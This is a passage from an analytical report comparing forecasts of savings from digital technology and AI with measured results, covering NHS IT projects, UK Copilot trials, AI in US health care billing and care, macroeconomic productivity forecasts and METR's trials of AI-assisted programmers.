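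Some of the benefit came from text messages, which NHS organisations could send free through the service to remind patients of appointments. In a sample of these organisations, reminders cut missed appointments by 30–50%, and the reported cost of a missed appointment ranged from £18 to £240. The department used the lowest figures, 30% and £18, when it extrapolated to the rest of the health service.

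The National Audit Office found the department's general approach structured and logical, and confirmed that its figures matched the supporting summaries. It did not validate the individual estimates, and none of the project teams had commissioned the independent review that the department's guidance recommended. The £40 million net gain is therefore plausible but unproven. Part of the gain is also clinic time, which doesn't reduce anyone's budget.

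Digital X-ray storage had almost repaid its cost by the same date. Hospitals stopped buying film and chemicals, and the average time from taking an image to finishing the report fell from 144 hours to 42. Appointment booking looks even better, with benefits nearly three times its cost, but those benefits include a value for the time patients no longer spent chasing referrals.

The successful projects replaced something hospitals were already paying for, such as film or a local email server, and staff could work much as before. Care records could save money only if thousands of doctors and nurses changed how they treated patients, a difference that a forecaster could have seen in 2002.

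### The £45 billion estimate and the AI trials

In January 2025, the UK government estimated savings of more than £45 billion a year from digitising public services. Of that, £36 billion comes from simplifying and automating work, so the estimate depends heavily on staff changing how they work. It also makes no allowance for the few projects that could go as badly as Phoenix, Canada's federal payroll system.

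Civil servants in a trial of Microsoft's Copilot reported saving 26 minutes a day, but the trial had no comparison group. The Department for Work and Pensions later compared Copilot users with colleagues who didn't have it, and estimated a saving of 19 minutes a day. That design is better, although the estimate still relied on what staff reported.

The Department for Business and Trade gave staff 1,000 Copilot licences between October and December 2024, and evaluators watched some staff carry out set tasks. Copilot users summarised reports and wrote emails faster and better than other staff. They made presentations faster but worse, and they analysed spreadsheets more slowly and less accurately. Most users were satisfied, but the evaluators found no robust evidence that the time saved was making the department more productive.

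A small gain could still justify the licence. If an official costs £45,000 a year, Copilot's list price of about £277 a year is equivalent to less than three minutes of their work a day. Using the saved time to reduce a budget is harder, because the time is spread across many people. If 20 people in an office each save 19 minutes a day, together they save more than six hours, or nearly one full-time job.

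In March 2025, the Commons Public Accounts Committee warned that old technology and poor data could prevent departments from using AI well. An estimated 28% of central government's systems were outdated in 2024, and the government had not funded repairs for 21 of the 72 that posed the highest risk. About half of the digital and data jobs that the civil service advertised that year went unfilled. Replacing the outdated systems will take more projects of the kind that Flyvbjerg and Budzier studied, and the £45 billion does not include their cost.

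## AI in health care: savings forecasts and first results, 2016 to 2026

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies most of today's AI, told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it was obvious that AI would do better than radiologists within five years, though he said it might take ten.

Hospitals kept training radiologists. In 2025 American programmes offered a record 1,208 places for new radiologists, Deena Mousa reported that year in the magazine Works in Progress. Radiologists earned an average of $520,000, 48% more than in 2015, or roughly a tenth more after inflation. The Mayo Clinic, a large hospital group, employed more than 400 of them, 55% more than in 2016, according to The New York Times. Hinton told the newspaper that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only the analysis of images. He thought he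 had been wrong about the timing but right about the direction.

Hinton's forecast was more accurate about the technology than about jobs. By 2017 researchers at Stanford had a program that detected pneumonia on chest X-rays better than the radiologists they tested it against. But Mousa cites a study in which radiologists spent only 36% of their time reading images, and the rest on work such as advising other doctors, supervising scans and teaching. Software that halved the reading time would free 18% of a radiologist's day.

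Faster reading may also lead to more scans. When hospitals replaced film with digital images in the 2000s, radiologists read each scan much more quickly, and Americans' use of scans rose by about 60% between 2000 and 2008, though better scanners probably account for some of that rise. Hinton gave no figure for savings, so his forecast has no realization ratio. Radiologists need at least five years of training after medical school, so a country that had followed his advice and stopped training them in 2016 would now have a shortage.

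### How the main savings forecast was built

In January 2023, Sahni, Stein and colleagues published the best-known forecast in dollars, *The Potential Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Healthcare Spending*. They estimated that wider use of AI could save 5–10% of American health spending, or $200 billion to $360 billion a year in 2019 dollars. They thought these savings were "attainable within the next five years", a period that ends in January 2028. Three of the four researchers worked at McKinsey, which had forecast the savings from barcodes fifty years earlier, and the fourth was David Cutler, a health economist at Harvard.

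The figure is a technical potential because it assumes that adoption "reaches full scale". It is net of the yearly cost of running the AI, whereas RAND's $77 billion estimate for electronic records was gross.

For hospitals, the researchers subtracted $96 billion of profit from 2019 revenue of $1,192 billion, which left costs of $1,096 billion. They divided these costs into administration ($250 billion), medical labour ($508 billion) and other medical costs ($338 billion), then matched each of eight areas of work that AI could improve to one of the three. For example, software that predicts which patients are about to get worse belongs to "quality and safety", which mostly affects medical labour. They estimated net savings in that area of $15 billion to $25 billion. That is 3–5% of the labour cost, but their chart shows 2–4%, so the figures are evidently rough. The estimated savings for hospitals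 across all eight areas totalled $60 billion to $120 billion.

They did the same for doctors' practices and private insurers. For public insurers and for other care, such as dentistry and home nursing, they scaled the results from the most similar group.

| Group | Total costs, 2019 | Net saving per year | Share of saving from administration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private insurers | $1,135bn | $80bn–$110bn | 20% |
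| Hospitals | $1,096bn | $60bn–$120bn | 40% |
| Doctors' practices | $711bn | $20bn–$60bn | 50% |
| Public insurers | $511bn | $30bn–$40bn | 20% |
| Other care | $817bn | $10bn–$30bn | 50% |
| **All groups** | | **$200bn–$360bn** | **35%** |

The costs in the table add up to more than the country spent on health care, because an insurer's costs include what it pays to hospitals and doctors. This makes it easy to count a saving twice. Both the hospitals' list and the insurers' list include preventing readmissions, in which patients return to the hospital soon after going home. If AI prevents a readmission, the insurer might avoid a $15,000 bill and the hospital might avoid spending $12,000 on the patient. The country would save $12,000 worth of resources, but a forecaster who added the two savings would report $27,000.

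The percentages are the weakest part of the forecast. Sahni and colleagues took them from "our experience working with healthcare organizations" because there were few experiments, and they warned that their evidence was less rigorous than economists usually expect. RAND at least started from published studies, though it kept only the favourable ones. Nobody outside McKinsey can check its consultants' experience, which probably over-represents organisations that want to adopt a technology and can afford help with it.

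Their case studies are all successes, and some would not lower anyone's spending. One hospital was losing surgery to its rivals. Its operating rooms were fully booked on paper, but surgeons used them only about 60% of the time. AI scheduling created 30% more open time, which made it easier to fit in urgent cases. This made the hospital more efficient, but it presumably used the time to perform more operations, which insurers would have paid for.

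Another example fits the forecast better. An insurer used AI to identify the members most likely to be readmitted, and care managers focused on them. Readmissions in that group fell by about 55%. But there was no comparison group, and people chosen because they have recently been very ill often improve anyway, so some of the fall may have happened without the program.

The forecast also leaves out one-time implementation costs, which Sahni and colleagues put at 1.0 to 1.5 times the annual net saving, or $200 billion to $540 billion nationwide. At that cost, a project would pay for itself in 12 to 18 months, which is an excellent return, but the estimate excludes replacing core computer systems and the final stage of changing how staff work. Those were the expensive parts of England's care records and Canada's payroll projects.

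The forecast will also be hard to judge in 2028 because it covers only technology that existed in 2022. According to a footnote, generative AI, the kind that writes text, would add to the savings. Most of the AI that hospitals have bought since then is generative, so if savings appear by 2028, some of them will come from tools the forecast excluded.

### Chan's objection and the 2026 update

The final version of the forecast appeared in a 2024 book with a reply by David Chan, a physician and economist at Stanford. Sahni and colleagues blamed the slow adoption of AI mainly on management problems such as old technology, scattered data and a shortage of talent. In *Comment on "The Potential Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Health Care Spending"*, Chan (2024) objected that other industries have these problems too, so they can't explain why health care is slower to adopt AI.

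Chan's explanation was that American doctors and hospitals have not usually increased profits by cutting costs. Insurers pay most of them for each visit, test or operation (fee-for-service), and many face little competition. Whoever adopts AI will use it for their own benefit, and if that benefit doesn't include lower costs, Chan wrote, the savings may not arrive "even with highly effective technologies".

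Chan's main example was electronic records. Few hospitals bought them until the government paid, and hospitals rarely connected their records to anyone else's until the law required it.

The comparison with electronic records is useful, although hospitals have bought some kinds of AI quickly without a subsidy. *The barriers to realizing AI's promise in health care* (Owens 2026) describes an October 2026 report by the Peterson Health Technology Institute, a non-profit that evaluates medical technology. The report found that AI had spread fastest in billing and claims, where it fits fee-for-service payment and makes money for the buyer. AI that helps to treat patients had spread much more slowly, partly because insurers often have no way to pay for it. Both findings are consistent with Chan's argument.

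Sahni and Cutler returned to the subject in August 2026, with three new co-authors, in *The Value Opportunity from Artificial Intelligence in U.S. Health Care Spending* (Sahni, O'Gorman and colleagues, 2026). The title again describes the savings as an opportunity, a word used for technical potential. The paper is easily confused with a separate estimate in McKinsey's *Future of US healthcare*, which puts the "improvement opportunity" at 9–15% of national health spending. That range is higher than the 5–10% of 2023, but it doesn't show that McKinsey now expects more from AI, because it also includes moving patients to cheaper places of care, medical advances and new ways of organising treatment.

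With just over a year left, there is little sign of savings as large as those forecast. PYMNTS's *Algorithms Now Argue Over Your Medical Bill* reports that UnitedHealth Group, the largest American health insurer, expected AI to save it nearly $1 billion in 2026. HCA Healthcare, a large hospital chain, expected about $400 million. Both figures are projections, and UnitedHealth's is about 1% of the saving forecast for private insurers.

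Productivity has not improved either. In another McKinsey article, *What to expect in US healthcare in 2027 and beyond*, Patel and Singhal (2026) calculate from official data that productivity in health care delivery fell by about 1% a year between 2019 and 2025, while productivity in the private economy grew by 2% a year. This is weak evidence about AI, because the pandemic disrupted hospitals during those years and few hospitals used much AI for most of the period. Still, the decline means that any savings from AI so far have been too small to offset whatever else was making hospitals less productive.

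### Time saved by AI note-taking

Many doctors now use an AI scribe, which listens to a consultation and drafts the notes. AI scribes are the most direct remedy for the typing that came with electronic records, and researchers have measured their effects better than those of most other medical AI.

The largest comparison, published in JAMA in 2026, covered five American academic medical centres, where more than 1,800 clinicians had adopted an AI scribe and about 6,770 had not. Adopters' time in the electronic record fell by about 15 minutes per eight hours of scheduled appointments, relative to non-adopters. They also saw about one more patient every two weeks. Clinicians were not randomly assigned to the tools, so adopters may have been those with the most to gain.

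A smaller trial at UCLA did randomly assign its 238 doctors to one of two AI scribes or to neither. One scribe cut the time spent writing each note by about 10% compared with the control group, and the other made no clear difference. A forecast based only on the first scribe would have overestimated how much time scribes in general save.

The 15 minutes a day that an AI scribe saves is about 3% of an eight-hour day. That time may be worth a good deal to a doctor who would otherwise finish notes at home, and the scribe lets the doctor look at the patient instead of a keyboard. But the saved time doesn't reduce a budget. Under fee-for-service, if the doctor uses it to see another patient, an insurer pays for another visit, so the revenue that covers the scribe's cost adds to health care spending.

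### The insurers' $942 million

An AI scribe can also raise the price of a visit, because fuller notes support more billing codes. Electronic records already had the same effect in some hospitals. AI makes it much cheaper to search a patient's record for every condition that could be added to the bill.

In September 2026 the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association, a federation of health insurers, estimated that its members had paid an extra $942 million between 2023 and 2025 because hospitals were recording more patients as having complex conditions (Bot Mutiny, *BCBSA*, 2026). Using anonymised insurance claims, the association traced about 70% of the extra cost to secondary diagnoses, which are conditions other than the main reason for a hospital stay. One of its examples was anaemia after major bowel surgery. Software can find such a diagnosis easily because a single laboratory result can justify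 it, and the diagnosis can move the whole stay into a higher-paying category.

In an invented example, an insurer pays $10,000 for an ordinary hospital stay and $14,000 for a complex one. If a hospital with 1,000 stays a year raises the share it codes as complex from 47% to 60%, without its staff spending any more time with patients, the insurer pays $520,000 more a year, an increase of 4.4%.

Axios' *The quiet billing shift driving up health costs* (2026) describes an earlier analysis of the same insurers' claims by their data company, Blue Health Intelligence. At the top tenth of hospitals, the share of eligible admissions coded as complex rose from about 47% in April 2022 to almost 60% in March 2025. The share rose by about four percentage points at the other hospitals.

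Blue Cross Blue Shield Association's *Study suggests AI is boosting hospital billing* checks whether patients were really sicker by comparing diagnoses of anaemia caused by bleeding, including after childbirth, with the blood transfusions that doctors give for severe cases.

| Share of patients | 2022 | Early 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Anaemia diagnosis, hospitals with fast growth in coding | 3% | 15% |
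| Transfusion, same hospitals | 0.7% | 0.9% |
| Anaemia diagnosis, other hospitals | 5% | 7% |
| Transfusion, other hospitals | 0.6% | 1.1% |

In the fast-growing group, diagnoses rose by 12 percentage points but transfusions rose by only 0.2 points. Transfusions rose by more than 0.2 points in the other hospitals, even though diagnoses there barely changed. Severe anaemia is unlikely to have become five times as common in the fast-growing group with so little change in treatment.

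The extra diagnoses could still be correct, since most people with mild anaemia need iron, not a transfusion. The fast-growing hospitals also started with a lower rate than the others, so some had probably been missing cases. Catching up with the 7% at other hospitals would explain four points of the 12-point rise. Companies that sell the software told Healthcare Dive that their tools correct years of incomplete records and that the billing system is at fault (LaPointe, 2026, *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree*). They may be right about the billing system, because if a mild condition that needs almost no treatment adds thousands of dollars to a bill, even honest and thorough coding will raise spending.

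There is less evidence that AI caused the increase. The Blue Cross Blue Shield Association's published comparisons group hospitals by how fast their coding grew, so the first group would show faster growth whatever the reason. The association's *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability* bases the link to AI on timing, which "aligns to" announcements by software companies and hospitals' answers to surveys. Discussing the $942 million, Razia Hashmi, the association's vice president of clinical affairs, asked why two similar hospitals with similar patients should diverge. Hashmi accepted that there might be "an element of correct coding" but thought "technology-enabled upcoding" more likely (Muoio, 2026, *Hospitals' use of AI coding tools cost BCBSA plans $942M more*).

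That suspicion is reasonable, but a hospital's coding can also diverge because it hired more coders or a new billing consultant. A better test would compare how each hospital's coding changed after it started using AI with how coding changed over the same period at hospitals that started later, much as Agha did for electronic records.

The insurers have an interest in the answer because they negotiate prices with these hospitals, and a finding that hospitals overcharge gives them a reason to pay less. HealthLeaders, a publication for hospital executives, presented an earlier version of the research as a sign of how insurers might argue against hospitals. According to HealthLeaders, the insurers estimated that coding accounted for about 20% of a 9% rise in hospital costs per member between 2023 and 2024, or nearly two percentage points.

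The American Hospital Association, whose members also have an interest, replied that the $942 million analysis "lacks the context" needed to judge the tools. A month earlier, in its *Fact Sheet* (2026), it had argued that patients are older and have more chronic disease, that simpler cases have moved out of hospital, and that the coding rules have changed. It cited a 5% rise between 2019 and 2024 in the case-mix index, a standard measure of how sick a hospital's patients are.

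These are good reasons to expect some increase everywhere. They explain the four-point increase at most hospitals better than the 13-point increase at the top tenth, unless those hospitals' patients changed much more than others' did. The case-mix index is weak evidence of such a change because it is calculated from the codes that hospitals submit. If AI adds more diagnoses to the bills, the index goes up even when the patients are the same.

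The hospitals' strongest argument is that insurers do the same thing. Medicare pays private insurers a fixed amount for each member of a Medicare Advantage plan, and pays more for members with more recorded illnesses. According to the fact sheet, the commission that advises Congress on Medicare reported in 2025 that upcoding had contributed to $40 billion in overpayments to these plans. That total is more than forty times the Blue Cross estimate, though it doesn't justify the hospitals' coding.

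The $942 million over two years is tiny next to the savings forecast. Blue Cross plans cover more than 100 million people, so it comes to less than $5 per member a year. The total in the earlier analysis was larger, at $2.3 billion nationally over three years, most of it for outpatient care, according to HFMA (2026), an association for hospital finance staff. The two totals cover different years and sets of claims, so the lower one doesn't mean the problem has shrunk. Either could grow quickly, since most hospitals have not yet increased their coding as much as the top tenth.

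Insurers, meanwhile, are using AI to audit claims and refuse payment. The hospital association complains that some insurers automatically reduce payments without reading the medical record, forcing hospitals to appeal. The 2023 forecast counted savings from software that helps hospitals with coding and disputed claims, and from software that helps insurers review claims and requests for approval before treatment. But each side can save on clerks while creating more work for the other. Sahni and colleagues left marketing out of their total because one organisation's gain is another's loss, and the same reasoning applies to much of billing.

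Mehmet Oz, who runs Medicare and Medicaid, said in September 2026 that AI would "turbocharge" medical billing and raise costs in the short term, but that the long-term savings would be worth it (Hughes 2026, *AI will inflate healthcare costs before lowering them, Oz says*). His forecast resembles the J-curve, but higher billing isn't an investment in new ways of working. Getting better at billing doesn't teach a hospital how to provide cheaper care later, and it brings in income that the hospital will want to keep.

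### More care, as well as higher bills

Higher coding mostly moves money from insurers to providers, but extra care uses the time of nurses, technicians and machines, and it may make patients healthier. If the insurer in the invented example had paid the extra $520,000 for scans, it would have spent the same amount, but some patients would have learned something about their health.

AI could raise this kind of spending too. *Care recommendations by large language models were associated with higher healthcare costs* (Xi, 2026) summarises a study of 200 cases in which language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, recommended tests and referrals. The models' recommendations cost 3.2 times as much as physicians' recommendations.

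The ratio compares the cost of recommended care, and nobody's actual spending rose by that much. A doctor who uses such a model will ignore many of its suggestions. If a doctor's own plan costs $100 and the model's costs $320, a doctor who accepts a tenth of the extra $220 in care will spend $122. A 22% increase would still be large if it happened across a health system. It would be more than twice the highest savings that Sahni and colleagues forecast, although tests and referrals are only part of health spending.

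Some of the extra tests might be worth having. Cost alone doesn't show whether the models found illnesses that the physicians missed or were just cautious. It may have been caution, since a model can suggest another scan without having to book it, explain it to the patient or deal with a false alarm. Developers can probably change this by instructing a model to consider costs, and newer models may behave differently.

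The Peterson institute expects that spending would rise sharply if AI delivered care itself and insurers paid for each use, as they pay for each visit. The number of doctors limits how many visits a clinic can provide, but software can monitor or advise thousands more patients at little extra cost.

### Where payment is fixed per patient

The same software could lower costs if the provider kept the money it didn't spend. Under capitation, an insurer pays a provider a fixed yearly sum for each patient, whatever care the patient needs. A readmission then costs the provider money instead of bringing it in. Kocher, Zhao and Duffy, in *Thinking About the Impact of AI on U.S. Health Care Costs*, expect AI to raise spending in the short to medium term under fee-for-service, even as it improves access and quality. They think its effect would be clearly different where payment depends on results.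 They call their article a thought exercise, and it contains no measurements.

The evidence for savings under fixed payment is thin. Sahni and colleagues describe a doctors' group that was responsible for the total cost of patients with one chronic disease, about 10% of whom were admitted to hospital each month. The group built a model to predict which patients would be admitted next. Results from an early version suggested that better care could cut hospital spending by several percentage points, but the group had not yet used the model widely, so this figure was also a forecast.

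Fixed payment may also fail to cover the cost of setting up AI. In an invented example, an insurer pays a clinic $6,000 a year for each patient, and the clinic spends all of it. AI monitoring costs $200 per patient a year and prevents $500 of hospital care, for a net saving of $300. The range in the 2023 forecast implies a setup cost of $300 to $450 per patient.

- If the insurer keeps paying $6,000, the clinic recovers its investment within 18 months and then gains $300 per patient a year.
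- If the insurer sees the lower costs and cuts the payment to $5,700 after one year, the clinic has gained $300 in total. It breaks even at best and may lose $150.

In the second case, the AI works as promised and the country saves money every year, but the clinic would have been better off not buying it. This is one way to understand the Peterson institute's conclusion that fixed payments improve the incentives but don't sufficiently reward providers for redesigning their work. An insurer could solve the problem by promising not to change the payment for several years, though it would then wait longer for its own savings.

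Coleman, in *Could the VA Be the Key to Lowering the Cost*, proposes starting with the Veterans Health Administration, the federal health service for former members of the armed forces. It runs its own hospitals and doesn't depend on billing insurers for most of its care, so it has little to gain from additional tests. Coleman, who works for the Paragon Health Institute, a think tank, argues from these incentives and doesn't report results. The agency would be a good place for a trial because any saving should show up in one organisation's budget. Even a clear success there would be weak evidence about hospitals that lose income when their patients need less care.

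Fixed payment doesn't end disputes over coding either. Payers usually adjust the fixed sum for how sick each patient is, because providers would otherwise avoid the sickest people. That adjustment is the source of the Medicare Advantage overpayments. A clinic with a fixed budget would have equally good reasons to use AI to prevent hospital stays and to find more diagnoses.

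## AI in the whole economy: forecasts and first measurements, 2023 to 2026

After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, economists began to forecast how generative AI would affect national productivity. Their estimates for the United States ranged from less than a tenth of a percentage point of extra growth a year to about 1.5 points. Much of that range comes from putting different numbers into the same short formula. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares two influential 2024 forecasts that reached very different answers for this reason.

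The formula rests on a theorem by the economist Charles Hulten. When a technology makes some tasks cheaper, total factor productivity (TFP) rises by roughly those tasks' share of the economy multiplied by the fall in their cost. *AI Economics* (2026) writes this for AI as four factors:

- Gain in TFP = share of tasks AI can do × share of those worth automating × labour's share of costs × labour saved per task

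### Acemoglu's estimate, step by step

Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, published the best-known low forecast in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). It covers the following ten years.

| Input | Value | Where it came from | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of work AI can do or speed up | 19.9% | Ratings of job tasks against GPT-4, 2023 | 19.9% |
| Share of that work worth automating | 23% | A study of the cost of computer vision | 4.6% |
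| Labour saved per task | 27% | Average of two experiments | 1.2% |
| Labour's share of costs | 57% | Industry data | 0.7% |

The two experiments were the customer-support study that British officials cite, which found a gain of 14%, and a trial in which ChatGPT cut the time people spent on writing tasks by 40%. Acemoglu's resulting estimate is a gain of 0.7% over the decade, or 0.07 percentage points a year. He thought even this might be too high, because both experiments covered fairly easy tasks and AI would do less well on harder ones.

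Acemoglu's 0.7% is worth around $210 billion a year in an economy of about $30 trillion. Sahni and colleagues forecast savings of at least $200 billion a year from American health care alone. Their figure is a technical potential and Acemoglu's is closer to a prediction, but if both came true, AI would save almost nothing outside health care.

### What the higher forecasts change

Economists at Goldman Sachs had published a much higher forecast in March 2023. They estimated that AI could automate about a quarter of American work, adding just under 1.5 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth for ten years. In Acemoglu's estimate, only 4.6% of tasks passed the cost test, and AI saved about a quarter of the labour on each. Goldman's economists applied no such test. They assumed that AI would do all of the automated work and that most displaced workers would find other productive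 jobs.

The two forecasts also cover different periods and use different measures. Goldman's ten years start only once adoption is widespread, while Acemoglu's started in 2024. Goldman forecasts labour productivity and Acemoglu forecasts TFP. Labour productivity rises by more than TFP because firms buy more equipment as they become more productive, so Acemoglu's 0.7% corresponds to a labour productivity gain of about 1.2%. Goldman's forecast adds up to about 15%, more than ten times as much.

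Smaller changes to the inputs also make a large difference:

| Change to Acemoglu's inputs | TFP gain over ten years |
|---|---|
| None | 0.7% |
| AI can do 60% of tasks, not 20% | 2.1% |
| Half of those tasks are worth automating, not 23% | 1.5% |
| AI saves 40% of the labour, not 27% | 1.0% |
| All three | 6.8% |

The last row comes to about 0.7 points a year, which matches the estimate by Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel (2024), the other forecast in the MIT comparison, as reported in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026). *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) lists other forecasts. The OECD expects AI to add 0.4 to 1.3 points a year to labour productivity growth in the countries most exposed to it, while the Penn Wharton Budget Model projects that AI will raise GDP by only 1.5% by 2035.

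Some of Acemoglu's inputs are out of date because AI has improved since 2024. The 20% was based on whether a 2023 language model could at least halve the time a task takes. Programmers now give whole tasks to AI agents such as Claude Code and Codex, so the share of work that AI can do is larger. The 23% was always a poor fit because it describes vision systems that a firm had to build and train for each use, whereas a firm can pay to use an existing language model. The firm still has to connect the model to its own data and redesign the work, and no one has measured that cost across the economy.

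The 27% is also out of date, because both experiments used models from before mid-2023. Newer models probably save more on many tasks, although the trials described below show how hard this is to measure. Acemoglu's caution about how quickly firms adopt AI is less out of date, because adoption also depends on managers, regulators and customers.

*Contra Acemoglu on AI* raises a different objection, that the estimate leaves out AI's effect on research and development. If AI speeds up invention even modestly, it could double productivity growth without automating many ordinary jobs. This is a fair criticism of any forecast that claims to cover all of AI's effects, because a list of today's tasks can't include products that AI might help invent.

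### When slow tasks hold back the rest

Hulten's formula works well for small changes and badly for very large ones, because repeated improvements to the same task save less each time, as with the clinic's paperwork. Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones (2019) applied Baumol's argument to AI in a model where bottlenecks limit growth even as machines take over most tasks.

The limit depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for a shortage of another. When it is below 1, every task is essential, and economists call the slow ones "weak links". The arithmetic is simplest when the elasticity is 0.5. If tasks making up a share *s* of the economy produce *n* times as much, and nothing else changes, then:

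- New output / old output = 1 / (*s*/*n* + 1 − *s*)

If AI takes over a third of the economy's tasks and doubles their output, total output rises by 20%. A tenfold increase raises it by 43%, a hundredfold increase by 49%, and an infinite one by 50%. Nearly all the gain comes from the first tenfold increase, because after that the other two-thirds of the economy limits total output.

Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti of Stanford think the elasticity is lower still, at about 0.3. Their formula for the limit, with *σ* as the elasticity, is:

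- Largest possible output / old output = (1 / (1 − *s*))^(*σ*/(1 − *σ*))

| Share of economy automated without limit | *σ* = 0.3 | *σ* = 0.5 | *σ* = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (about the size of software) | +0.9% | +2% | +6% |
| 33% (half of all paid labour) | +19% | +50% | +238% |

Jones and Tonetti round the 19% down to 18%, and call it a small gain for infinite productivity in a third of the economy. This is partly because they assume that nothing else changes, so displaced workers add nothing elsewhere. If machines accounted for a third of national income, and everyone whose job AI took moved into the remaining human jobs and doubled output there, the same model would give a gain of 48%. Retraining accountants as electricians would take years and go less smoothly than that, but a forecast for several decades should allow for some movement between jobs.

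Jones and Tonetti used American data since 1950 to study the effects of automation over time. They estimate that machines have improved at their tasks at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs, and that most of the gain from automation came from moving tasks from people to these faster-improving machines. If firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, at least 87% of the growth in business TFP since then would have been lost.

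That history is uncertain because nobody keeps records of which tasks firms automated in which year. Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to estimate this, a step they call "heroic". If the true rate of automation was half the tool's estimate, the minimum gap between machines and people falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1.

They then ran two versions of the model forward. In the first, AI continues the historical pattern, and growth rises only to 2.5% a year by 2075. Income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than it would be with constant growth. In the second, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040, but if people must always do a few per cent of the tasks, it eventually falls to the rate at which people improve, assumed to be 0.5% a year. The second version starts from growth of 4.2% a year,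 well above what the United States has recorded, so the economy is not yet on that path.

### If machines do nearly everything

Without weak links, the model behaves very differently. If machines can do every task, including building more machines, then output depends only on how many machines there are and how good they are. The stock of machines grows as follows:

- Growth of machines = share of output invested × output per dollar of machines − depreciation

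Jones and Tonetti assume that a country invests 20% of its output, that machines lose 5% of their value a year, and that each dollar of machines produces 40 cents of output. Growth is then 0.20 × 0.40 − 0.05, or 3% a year. If better AI doubles the output per dollar of machines, growth rises to 11%, and another doubling raises it to 27%. When machines also do the research that improves machines, growth leads to further improvements and keeps accelerating.

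Karger and colleagues describe a review by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu (2024), who put the odds of such explosive growth by 2100 at about 50% if developers build AI that can broadly replace human labour. They also list what could prevent it, including regulation, physical limits and the difficulty of making AI do what people want.

The main disagreement is about how soon the last human tasks will be automated. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor finds much of Charles Jones's reasoning sensible but expects automation to come earlier than Jones assumes, and therefore expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Jones replies in effect that research has weak links too, since computers invert matrices quickly but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert.

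AI can already take on some of those decisions, so Jones's example may not last. But growth also depends on building sites, clinical trials and power stations, where a clever program can't simply speed up the work. In *AI与我们的经济未来* (Jones, 2026), a Chinese translation of the journal version, Jones allows that growth could exceed 5% a year once AI has removed almost all the weak links. The translation also notes that Jones has worked for Anthropic, an AI company, since June 2026, and that the company first made contact after the article was finished.

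### What economists and other forecasters expect

Between October 2025 and February 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute, a group that studies prediction, ran a survey about AI and the economy. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* summarises answers from 69 economists, 52 AI experts from industry and policy, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of accurate predictions, and 401 members of the public.

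Respondents first gave probabilities for three scenarios of how capable AI would be by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a useful assistant. In the moderate one, it can do almost any freelance programming job that takes a person five days. In the rapid one, it surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks and works as cheaply and reliably as they do. On average, economists gave the slow scenario a probability of 39%, the moderate one 47% and the rapid one 14%.

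They then forecast growth. The table shows the median forecast of annual GDP growth over the five years leading up to each date.

| Group | 2030, all things considered | 2030, rapid progress | 2050, all things considered | 2050, rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
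| General public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

The economists expected some help from AI. Their forecast of 2.5% growth was close to the 2.4% average of the previous five years, but most official and private forecasts for the late 2020s were around 2%, because the workforce is ageing. Growth of 3.5% instead of 2.5% would leave the economy 25% larger in 2050.

The economists most often explained their low forecasts by pointing out that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity. They also mentioned trade wars, climate change, falling immigration, and shortages of power, chips and data centres. A few thought that rapid progress could itself damage growth, through social unrest or a mass exit from work. The respondents with the highest forecasts expected scientific breakthroughs to outweigh all of this.

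The forecast of 3.5% seems low for a world in which AI beats people at most tasks. With Jones and Tonetti's pessimistic elasticity of 0.3, automating two-thirds of the economy without limit would multiply output by 1.6. Spread over 20 years, that is about 2.4 extra points of growth a year, close to what rapid progress added to the AI experts' forecast for 2050. It added only one point to the economists' forecast, so they must expect firms to leave a good deal of very capable AI unused for a long time. But they were far from certain, and the median economist's 80% range for 2050 under rapid progress ran from 1% to 7%.

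Karger and colleagues found that respondents disagreed more about what powerful AI would do to the economy than about how soon it would arrive. Better measurements of AI's abilities therefore won't settle much of the argument. The sample is also small, because only 3% of the experts invited completed the survey, and those who did may have been unusually interested in the subject.

### Programmers who misjudged their own speed

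Some of the best evidence on the labour saved per task comes from software, which AI was supposed to transform first. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, ran a trial between February and June 2025 with 16 experienced programmers working on open-source projects they knew well. The programmers listed 246 tasks, and METR decided at random which ones they could use AI for.

The programmers predicted that AI would cut the time their tasks took by 24%, and outside experts in economics and machine learning expected almost 40%. The tasks took 19% longer with AI, so the realization ratio of the programmers' forecast is below zero. Even after finishing, the programmers believed that AI had made them 20% faster. That error is a reason for caution about every estimate that relies on workers' own reports, including the British Copilot trial's.

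The programmers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, according to *AI coding tools and productivity*, so the result describes AI that was out of date within a year. METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks, and reported the results in February 2026 (METR, 2026).

| Group | AI models | Change in time with AI | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
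| Original 16, early 2025 | Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| 10 of the original group, from August 2025 | Claude 4 and GPT-5 generation | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new programmers, from August 2025 | Claude 4 and GPT-5 generation | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both ranges in the second trial include zero, and METR considers the estimates unreliable because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30–50% of participants said they had held back tasks that they didn't want to risk doing without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made recruitment harder.

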